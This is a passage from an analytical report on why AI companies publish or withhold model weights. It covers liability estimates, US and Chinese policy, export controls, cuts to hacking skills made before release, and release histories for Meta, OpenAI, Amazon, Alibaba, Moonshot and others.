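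The directive will also take effect unevenly. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill to put it into national law. National law still governs cases that depend on fault, because the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive that proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

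### Putting a number on liability

For a given model,

expected liability = probability of a successful claim × damages × share the court assigns to the developer.

*D* is the extra amount that publication adds. As an invented example, take a disaster that causes $5 billion of damage.

| Case | Probability | Developer's share | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.2% | 40% | $4 million |
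| Open-weight model, low estimate | 1% | 20% | $10 million |
| Open-weight model, high estimate | 5% | 40% | $100 million |

The closed developer bears a larger share than in the low estimate because it could have blocked the attacker. In the earlier worked example, publishing earned $60 million more than keeping the model closed when the lead was ten months. The company would therefore still publish on the low estimate, where *D* is $6 million, but not on the high estimate, where *D* is $96 million.

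No evidence rules out either estimate. No court is known to have ordered a developer to pay for a stranger's misuse of downloaded weights, so nobody can calculate how often this happens or the average award. Most of the expected cost may come from rare disasters that have never happened. The developer's share depends on how judges treat intervening crimes and modified models. Each of the three numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so if the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

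The incentive to release weights also depends on how much a company could be forced to pay in damages. Moonshot can't lose more than it owns, and an American victim would struggle to collect from its assets in China. Amazon and Meta have far more to lose and own property almost everywhere. Liability therefore most strongly deters the large American companies, which otherwise have the best commercial reasons to publish weights.

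### The American argument over Chinese models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 started the argument of July 2026. In 2025, the US Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence before using their models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the launch that the White House could sanction such developers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3. The industry letter followed a day later, and the government did not impose a ban.

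Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some critics said it wanted a ban to protect its business. In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated one. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals or foreign armies. The statement proposed three other measures:

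- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale;
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

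The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that AI companies trained on other people's work without permission and now complain when others use theirs. It adds that a policy of worrying about capable models only when the wrong state has them is about China, not safety. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is an argument against the proposal for testing.

Mandatory testing could matter more to open developers than the dispute over a ban. If models are tested only with their safeguards in place, most developers could pass and publish. If testers assume that users will remove the safeguards, a capable open-weight model might fail where an identical closed model passed. Mandatory testing would then in effect ban the release of weights above a certain level of capability. Anthropic would let test results decide whether such models can be released, and because it sells closed models, it would gain if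 open ones failed.

In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order covering two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. An American company that had published the weights could not have switched its models off. Because such an order is possible, American developers have reason to be more careful about publishing their strongest models than the letter suggests.

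### What might make Beijing act

China's government can stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it likes. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. Open releases have also benefited the state by putting Chinese technology into foreign companies' products and putting pressure on American developers' prices. But Webster warns against reading Xi Jinping's praise for open source in July 2026 as settled policy, because the same speech demanded security and control.

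Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a ban. The strongest models need very expensive hardware, and dissidents would still have to reach the public through platforms the state monitors closely. Hacking is a more plausible trigger, particularly if a Chinese model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and someone used it for a major attack. Officials might also react to a demonstration that a model can help make a biological or chemical weapon.

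Even then, Beijing could instead require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse certain requests. Chinese officials may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or demand changes.

That last argument depends on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. When Webster wrote in August, the usual estimate was six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by only about two months on the Progress Index at its release, which would leave Beijing little time to notice an American incident, understand it and write a rule. The lag is longer for hacking, the capability that matters most here, so Beijing may have more time to respond to that risk.

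In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or an interface. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

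The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and the simplified licensing suggests it doesn't plan to end open releases. Still, the draft would give officials a routine way to block a release. It would also slightly favour closed models, since a company could serve foreign users a restricted model hosted in China without the licence it would need to deploy it abroad.

### Contracts give governments something to regulate

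Reseller fees give governments points of control that freely copied weights lack, because officials can see the agreements, usage records and payments behind the fees.

The American government could order a handful of cloud companies to stop serving Kimi, or forbid them to pay Moonshot. The Chinese government could tell Moonshot to refuse certain hosts, or treat a new agreement as an export. A victim who won a case in an American court might try to seize the fees Amazon or Microsoft owed Moonshot, which would partly overcome the difficulty of collecting in China.

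Regulating hosts through contracts could also help releases continue. Hosts can monitor users, block suspicious requests and withdraw a flawed version from customers who don't run the model themselves. Z.ai already requires the largest hosts of GLM-5.3 to pass a safety review. If most people can use a huge model only through a host, a government may accept its publication because it can regulate most use through the hosts. This reason doesn't apply to smaller models that people can run on a few desktop computers.

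### Removing dangerous skills before release

Developers have begun to change models so they can keep publishing them. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

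| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 had three months earlier. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth.

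Cuts to a model's hacking skill seem to have done little commercial harm. On a test of programming agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer can remove some hacking skill and still sell a first-rate programming model, the removal hardly affects whether releasing the weights is more profitable than withholding them. Deeper cuts would probably do more commercial harm, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

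Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and AI Frontiers notes that users can sometimes undo this training "with trivial ease". Leaving material out of the training data is harder to reverse because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, though a skilled group could do that with further training.

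Such measures would help a developer show in court that it took care, but they could also hurt its case. Moonshot, for example, has published figures showing that it knew about the danger, had a way to reduce it, and released a model that still solved 81% of the tasks.

These changes will probably keep publication acceptable as long as open-weight models remain worse than closed ones at hacking and nobody traces a disaster to an open-weight model. Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models, and OpenAI approved its own open-weight model in 2025 partly because it was weaker than the best closed models. A company that took the lead would lose that justification at the point when publishing its weights would bring the greatest lost sales and expected liability.

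Competition limits how much capability any one company will cut from its open models. An attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so Moonshot's restraint prevents little harm by itself, and a larger cut could also send paying customers to DeepSeek. Cuts large enough to prevent much harm would probably require a rule that binds every open developer in both China and the United States.

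## What American and European companies have done

American and European companies have often reversed their policies on publishing weights. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, kept its next flagship closed a year later, and published the weights of a large model again six months after that. The table lists the main decisions. A release delay of "none" means the weights came out on the day the model launched.

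| Date | Model | Weights published? | Release delay | Position at the time | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Yes, in November 2019 | Nine months from announcement | Leading | Fear of spam and offensive output |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | No | – | Leading | Income for research, the model's size, control of misuse |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | None | 71 days behind the frontier | Rivals were close, so openness gave little away |
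| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | No | – | Weak in internal tests, by press accounts | None specific to this model |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Yes | None | Behind OpenAI's own GPT-5 | A pledge to publish strong open models |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | No | – | Just behind three closed rivals | "Not suitable for open sourcing" |
| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Yes | None | A small model for laptops | Spreading control of AI |
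| 12 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder | No | – | Close to the best closed models | Meta's policy of opening only some models |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Yes | At least 66 days | Behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | Freedom to run models anywhere |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | Yes | None | 175 days behind the frontier | Customers want control |

### Meta from Llama to Behemoth

Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta let anyone download the weights. RedMonk records same-day publication for early versions and a 96-day wait for Llama 3.1, counted from Meta's announcement. This report doesn't count that wait as a release delay, because Meta was still training the largest version for part of that time and wasn't selling access to it.

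Mark Zuckerberg explained the policy in a July 2024 memo. He expected AI development to stay very competitive, so publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). In terms of the profit inequality, he was claiming that Meta's lead was short.

The first large exception was Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025 as the biggest Llama 4 model and one that would help train the smaller ones. According to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), Meta first planned to launch it that month, then in June, then in the autumn. Nusca (2025) reports that engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of "poor internal performance". Teams stopped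 testing the model after Meta announced its new Superintelligence Labs, and Meta never released the weights.

AI Frontiers treated Behemoth's delay as part of a turn away from openness, alongside Meta's new warnings about safety. The press accounts suggest more simply that Meta delayed the model because it was disappointing. Meta didn't sell access to it either. The delay would therefore not count as withholding a good model under the earlier rules for forecasting a single company.

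### How Meta came to close its best model

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). When an analyst asked about this on that day's earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Meta had never published everything. He said that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors". He also said that models approaching superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (Meta, 2025).

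The second answer is a commercial argument, close to Jamison and Yu's explanation of why openness brings less adoption among the best models. It conflicts with the 2024 memo, which dismissed the worry about helping competitors.

Meta had little income from AI models to protect at that point. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said on the same call that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg said Meta usually builds a product, spends a few years bringing it to a very large audience, and only then concentrates on making money from it. A forecaster who looked only at Meta's current sales would have missed the coming change. A company may close a model to protect a business it hasn't built yet, so the monthly earnings in the profit inequality have to include what the company hopes to earn later.

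Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 without public weights. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's main index, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Quartz (2026) reports that an unnamed Meta executive conceded gaps with those rivals. Meta was considering selling access to selected partners and hoped to open later versions.

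### Glimmer, Spark Open and Wonder

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta promised the same day to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026) gives the timing as "in coming weeks".

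In a long essay, Zuckerberg justified Meta's open releases by arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes a more practical reason, that Meta would "resume" open releases now that Superintelligence Labs was "up and running". Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after disappointing models, reassure investors and win government support.

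Zuckerberg also writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that Meta plans to give everyone a free version of its AI and earn money by auctioning extra computing power to people who want more. Meta was by then selling access to its models through an API, so it had begun to build the kind of business that loses revenue when a company publishes its model weights.

The weights Meta promised in August came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The model is Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it calls "our most capable models" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) and offers only through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, and about level with the best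 from OpenAI and Google.

Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3 in the meantime. The published model was Meta's best when Zuckerberg promised it, but at least two newer models had replaced it by the time people could download it. Some observers suspected that extra safety training had damaged the open version. Lambert thinks the training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point.

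The delay probably kept Muse Spark Open from counting as a frontier-level release. Lambert ranks it above GLM-5.2 and below Kimi K3. By the calculations given earlier, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from about March 2026, and Kimi K3 matched one from late April. If Artificial Analysis's Progress Index ranks the three models in the same order, Muse Spark Open was between six and eight months behind the frontier on 15 October. On 10 August, the same weights would have been four to six months behind, which is within the limit.

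### Whether Meta opens when it is behind

*Open Weight Durability* argues that Meta favours open weights only while it is behind. Meta's open releases of Llama fit this account, but its decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026 does not, because Meta admitted that it was behind at the time.

The alternative is that Meta publishes its second-best model. That fits October 2026 well and may also fit August. Meta trained the Wonder models in a new data centre that uses about a gigawatt, and training and testing models of that size takes months, so Zuckerberg very probably knew in August that Muse Spark 1.2 would soon have a successor. But the second-best rule does not fit the Llama years, when Meta published its strongest models.

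Meta's choices in both periods make sense if they depended on whether it was selling access to its models. Until 2025 it sold almost none, so it lost almost nothing by publishing its best model. In 2026 it built a paid service and withheld the weights of models that might attract customers. Muse Spark Open was no longer one of these, because anyone could already download Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Meta therefore lost few sales by publishing Muse Spark Open, except among customers who avoid Chinese models.

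This explanation came after the events, and one company's history can't prove it, but forecasters can test it. If it is right, Meta should publish Muse Wonder's weights only after it has a better model to sell, or after another company publishes the weights of a model about as good. If Meta published its newest flagship's weights on launch day while still selling access to the model, the explanation would be wrong.

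Zuckerberg's stated principles are a weaker guide. Fortune (2026) quotes him defending distillation by arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, Meta published Muse Spark Open under a licence. Lambert says its conditions also apply to the model's outputs, and he thinks it is legally uncertain whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

### OpenAI

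OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in June 2018. In February 2019 it withheld the weights of GPT-2, saying that people might use the model to produce spam or offensive text, and it released them nine months later. OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell when it withheld the weights, so this is one of the few cases where safety explains withholding a model better than profit does. Some critics at the time suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity.

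GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service. OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing it: selling access would help pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and an API would let OpenAI cut off people who misused it. OpenAI had had much the same worry about misuse with GPT-2, but now it also had income to protect, and this time it never published the weights.

OpenAI released its next open language model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, after pledging to publish strong open models again. AI Frontiers attributes the revived American interest in open models to competition from DeepSeek and Qwen. The timing limited how much revenue OpenAI stood to lose, because customers who wanted its best model still had to pay for GPT-5, which launched two days later.

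AI Frontiers argued that month that OpenAI and Meta were both settling on a strategy of releasing less advanced models openly and keeping their most advanced ones closed. Meta's releases of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open fourteen months later matched that description almost exactly.

### Amazon

Amazon moved in the opposite direction, toward releasing weights. Its earlier Nova models were closed, and as late as 2025 its cloud chief, Matt Garman, spoke against giving away a model that had cost billions. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the 1.1 trillion weights of Ergo, a model that uses 55 billion of them at a time.

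Garman's remark and the release may conflict less than they appear to. Amazon hasn't disclosed what Ergo cost, and a final training run near the frontier can cost less than $300 million. Garman was also talking about models that bring in no money, but Amazon expects to earn money by running Ergo on its own chips.

Ergo's position in the market gave Amazon little reason to keep it closed. Amazon's Peter DeSantis said it was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). It is close on some tests but not on others. The scores below come from Amazon and cover one public test, DeepSWE, and two that use private tasks from Amazon's own businesses.

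| Model | DeepSWE | Software engineering at Amazon | Very long tasks at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |

Ergo matches the best closed models on the public test but is well behind them on the private tests, particularly on very long tasks. Ergo's win over Kimi on the private tests deserves some caution, because Amazon chose the tasks and knows its own business better than Moonshot does. The gap between Ergo and the closed models is more convincing, since Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it.

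A closed Ergo would have competed with those models for the most demanding customers and probably lost. Amazon also sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud, so it doesn't need Ergo as its premium product. Instead, it charges $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, a fifth of Kimi K3's launch price. Amazon's comparison includes no stronger model of its own, so Amazon seems to have published its best one.

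### Nvidia and Google

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and sells no stronger closed model. Its policy is the easiest to predict because it earns its money from hardware, but Nemotron isn't good enough to count as a frontier-level release.

Google published the weights of influential language models such as BERT and T5 between 2018 and 2020, then kept its largest models closed as they became commercially valuable. Since February 2024 it has published Gemma, a family of smaller models distilled from its closed Gemini models. Gemma improves whenever Gemini does, so Google can keep releasing better open models for years without publishing its best. RedMonk suggests that Google uses its models partly to bring customers to its cloud business, a strategy that works whether or not Gemini is open.

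### Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines

Mistral became known in September 2023 by publishing a small model under a permissive licence. It released its first large model in February 2024 without publishing its weights. It published the second large model's weights that July, for research only, and the third's in December 2025, under a permissive licence. These policy changes look like a small company's attempts to find a product that customers will pay for. They can't have resulted from leading the frontier, because Mistral has never had the best model in the world.

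Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026. Lambert noted on 17 October that its weights were not yet out. By 1 December, a table from Amazon, a competitor, listed it among open-weight models, which implies that Mistral published the weights between those dates, within about seven weeks of the announcement. This evidence is indirect, and a forecaster who needs the exact date can check when the weights appeared on Hugging Face.

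Reflection also announced its first model, Beam, before the weights were ready, and Meta published Muse Spark Open ahead of both companies. Reflection's appeal to governments and Western businesses depends entirely on openness, so it would have to change its business to close its models.

Meta introduced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. Seven weeks later, Ergo and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small outperformed it in Amazon's programming tests. Inkling 2 Small beat both Muse Spark Open and Beam on all seven tests, and Mistral Large 4 on four.

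These companies have a reason to release weights even when better Chinese ones are available for free. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Before Muse Spark Open and Beam were released, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one. A Western company could therefore release a model far behind Moonshot's and still expect people to use it.

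### xAI and Anthropic

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching it. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. xAI was by then selling Grok 4. Weights this old cost xAI few sales, and they come too late to count as frontier-level.

Anthropic has never published the weights of a flagship Claude model. RedMonk reports that the company insists its main concern is the danger of models without safeguards. Anthropic also declined to offer its Mythos model to the general public, which cost it sales and makes the concern more credible. But Anthropic depends on selling access to its models and has no chip or cloud business that would benefit from cheap ones, so profit alone would also lead it to keep its weights private.

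### Who publishes the best model they have

| Company | Does it publish its best model? | Changes of course |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently yes | Closed to open in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Yes | None |
| Reflection | Yes, its only one | None |
| Mistral | Apparently yes | Open, closed, then open again |
| Thinking Machines | Probably | None |
| Meta | Not since April 2026 | Open to closed, then partly open |
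| OpenAI | Not since 2020 | Open to closed, then partly open |
| Google | No | Open to closed in the early 2020s |
| xAI | No, it publishes old ones | None |
| Anthropic | No, and it has published no flagship | None |

The companies with the strongest models all keep them closed. The profit inequality predicts this, but a company worried only about safety would do the same, because the strongest models are also the most dangerous. The cases that separate the two motives give conflicting evidence. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had nothing to sell, which suggests a safety motive. Meta withheld Muse Spark when its rivals' models were already better, which suggests a commercial one. Safety could still have been a reason, though, because a closed rival can block misuse in a way that Meta couldn't have done after publishing the weights.

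Before Muse Spark Open came out, RedMonk found that American companies often took a hundred days or more to publish weights, if they published them at all, and it suspected commercial motives. Ergo's same-day release is an exception that a company with a big cloud business can afford.

General statements of policy have predicted very little. Meta closed its flagship model less than two years after Zuckerberg's 2024 memo, and Garman's remark held true for about a year. Promises to release particular models have been more reliable. OpenAI released the open model it had pledged, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, though more than nine weeks after promising it in the "coming weeks". A forecaster should therefore take a company's promise about a named model seriously, allow for delays, and largely ignore its leaders' general statements about openness.

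## What Chinese companies have done

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of nearly all their main models since the middle of 2025. Alibaba has been less predictable. In August 2026 it published the weights of a model from Max, its top line, for the first time, but in November it launched the next Max model without public weights. In the table, "outside view" marks a reason suggested by journalists or researchers rather than by the company.

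| Date | Model | Weights published? | Release delay | Position at the time | Reason or promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Moonshot's first Kimi | No | – | A newcomer with few users | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | None | 130 days behind the frontier | Respect from other engineers |
| June 2025 | Baidu's Ernie 4.5 | Yes | About three months | A closed developer among open rivals | Pressure from those rivals (outside view) |
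| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Yes | None | Less prominent than DeepSeek | Regaining its place in China (outside view) |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 | Yes | Up to several weeks | Close to the leaders in programming | The models needed more work |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | No | – | Stronger than Alibaba's open models | Open models only in "developer-friendly sizes" |
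| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes, on 27 July | 11 days | 95 days behind the frontier | Letting anyone run and adapt it |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, in August | About a week, as scheduled | Second only to Claude Fable 5, by Alibaba's account | Lower costs for developers |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, on 4 November | 12 days | 64 days behind the frontier | Advancing "open intelligence" |
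| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | No | – | Ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in programming, by Alibaba's account | Smaller open versions to follow |

### Moonshot

Interconnected reports that Moonshot turned to open weights after its first Kimi model, which was closed, drew little interest. Moonshot began with small models, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) dates the first, Moonlight, to February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1.

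The first large release was Kimi K2, on 11 July 2025. Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025) describes it as an attempt to reclaim Moonshot's position in the Chinese market. Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, likewise saw the company as seeking fresh attention. Moonshot had few sales at that point, so it risked little revenue by releasing the weights and could gain a lot of publicity.

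Moonshot also benefits from DeepSeek's openness. Its engineers said K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025). If DeepSeek closed its models, Moonshot's research would probably become more expensive. But this benefit comes from DeepSeek's releases, so it isn't a reason for Moonshot to release its own models.

Moonshot then published K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in late 2025 and at more than $20 billion in May 2026.

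Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3 and published the weights 11 days later. It can't have earned much from the wait. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June. At that rate, it takes in about $9 million in 11 days, and it would have earned a good part of that even with the weights public. Moonshot also had too few chips to gain many more subscribers by waiting longer.

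The wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro was one day longer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot met that date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei announced support for running the model on its own chips, which suggests that one practical use of the delay is to give hosts and chipmakers time to prepare. A much longer delay would be an early sign that the incentive to release weights is weakening, but one extra day is too small a change to show that.

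K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. It nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, and Moonshot reports that it finished well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.2%. Moonshot therefore published a model that it believed had beaten one of OpenAI's best at a commercially valuable task. That counts a little against the idea that Chinese companies will stop publishing their models as soon as they catch up. However, the model was still two months behind on a broad index, and Moonshot has not yet had to decide whether to publish a model that leads overall.

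### DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax

DeepSeek has released model weights the most steadily. It published V2 in May 2024, V3 that December, R1 in January 2025, V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026. Its licence terms became looser over that period. Meinhardt and colleagues note that V3's licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1 was released under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

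A developer can release a preview's weights and sell access to a better-trained version. DeepSeek had the opportunity to do this in July 2026, when it put a finished V4-Flash on its API. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reports the company's claim that this model far surpassed the earlier preview of the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek later published the weights of V4.1-Flash, so any advantage it kept was temporary.

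Z.ai published GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 that September, also under the MIT licence, and has continued publishing models through GLM-5.3. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has a large cloud business, and both work with outside providers. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed models on site at Chinese public bodies. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies were using DeepSeek models, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Customers like these want the weights on their own machines. DeepSeek could deliver the weights under private contracts, but publishing them makes it much easier for customers to try a model first.

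MiniMax published its M2.7 model in April 2026 after a delay. In early August it said it would publish another new model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

### The delays of spring 2026

For a few weeks in the spring, it looked as though Chinese companies might all be stopping the release of model weights. In early April, AI Productivity's unsigned article *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six unpublished models from MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and the electronics and car maker Xiaomi. All four companies had said, in similar words, that the models needed more work and would eventually be open. The article suggested that regulators had pressured the companies, that each company had separately decided openness no longer made commercial sense, or that someone had coordinated a pause.

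Z.ai and MiniMax soon published GLM-5.1 and M2.7. *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days* dates these releases, and those of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, to between 7 and 24 April. Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that it scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's main index, higher than any other open-weight model at the time.

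Alibaba was the exception. It published two smaller Qwen3.6 models and kept the stronger ones closed.

Four large releases in 18 days are hard to reconcile with a lasting order from regulators. The companies said their models weren't ready, which fits Z.ai and MiniMax well enough. The suggestion that openness no longer made commercial sense turned out to be right for Alibaba, at least for its best models. A forecaster could have distinguished these cases by reading what each company had promised. AI Central reports that Alibaba had committed only to open models in "developer-friendly sizes", which left it free to withhold the large ones.

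The worry continued after the delays ended. In June, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Chinese releases and licences were tightening, with DeepSeek as an exception. Part of the evidence was K2.6's rule that big products must display Kimi's name, which Alderson treats as new, but K2 had carried much the same rule since July 2025. Within two months, Moonshot and Alibaba had both published larger and better models than any of their earlier ones, although both also introduced reseller fees. Alderson's point about Alibaba has held up better.

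### Alibaba

Alibaba launched its first Qwen model in April 2023 and became the world's most prolific publisher of model weights. Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Alibaba restricted the use of some Qwen2.5 models in 2024, but released Qwen3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in April 2025.

Meanwhile, Alibaba was starting to offer its strongest models only through its own interface. AI Central dates the change to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts it earlier, because Alibaba had kept the Max line closed from its start in January 2025. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba launched three closed models in three days. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the next Max model was also closed and that Alibaba had begun to charge for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool.

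Alibaba then reversed course. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights. Quartz (2026) reported at the full launch on 3 August that the weights would follow the next week. Alibaba published them in August.

Alibaba kept to the new policy for only one model. It launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights on 16 November, 15 weeks after Qwen3.8-Max. It said it would soon publish smaller versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

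### Why Alibaba opened one flagship and closed the next

Closed weights have been Alibaba's normal policy for Max models, so the release of Qwen3.8-Max needs more explaining than the closure of Qwen4-Max.

Cloud sales explain the normal policy, since an exclusive model draws customers to Alibaba's cloud. That business is growing fast. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that revenue from AI-related products was 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter, the 13th quarter in a row that it at least doubled from a year earlier.

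Alibaba's prices also suggest that it wants volume. It charged overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max. It charges a quarter less, $1.50 and $4.50, for the closed Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba had closed the model to charge more for it, it would have raised the price, though competition from strong open models may have prevented that.

Competition from Moonshot best explains the exception. While Alibaba withheld its best models, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns having the best open-weight model. The Decoder suggests that Alibaba partly wanted to break Kimi K3's momentum before Moonshot could publish the weights. The timing fits this explanation, as does the preview's price, which was a tenth of Alibaba's standard rate.

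But competition can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro only 12 days before Qwen4-Max came out, so the pressure was at least as strong in November as in July. Perhaps Alibaba needed one large release to win back developers' attention, and then saw less to gain from another.

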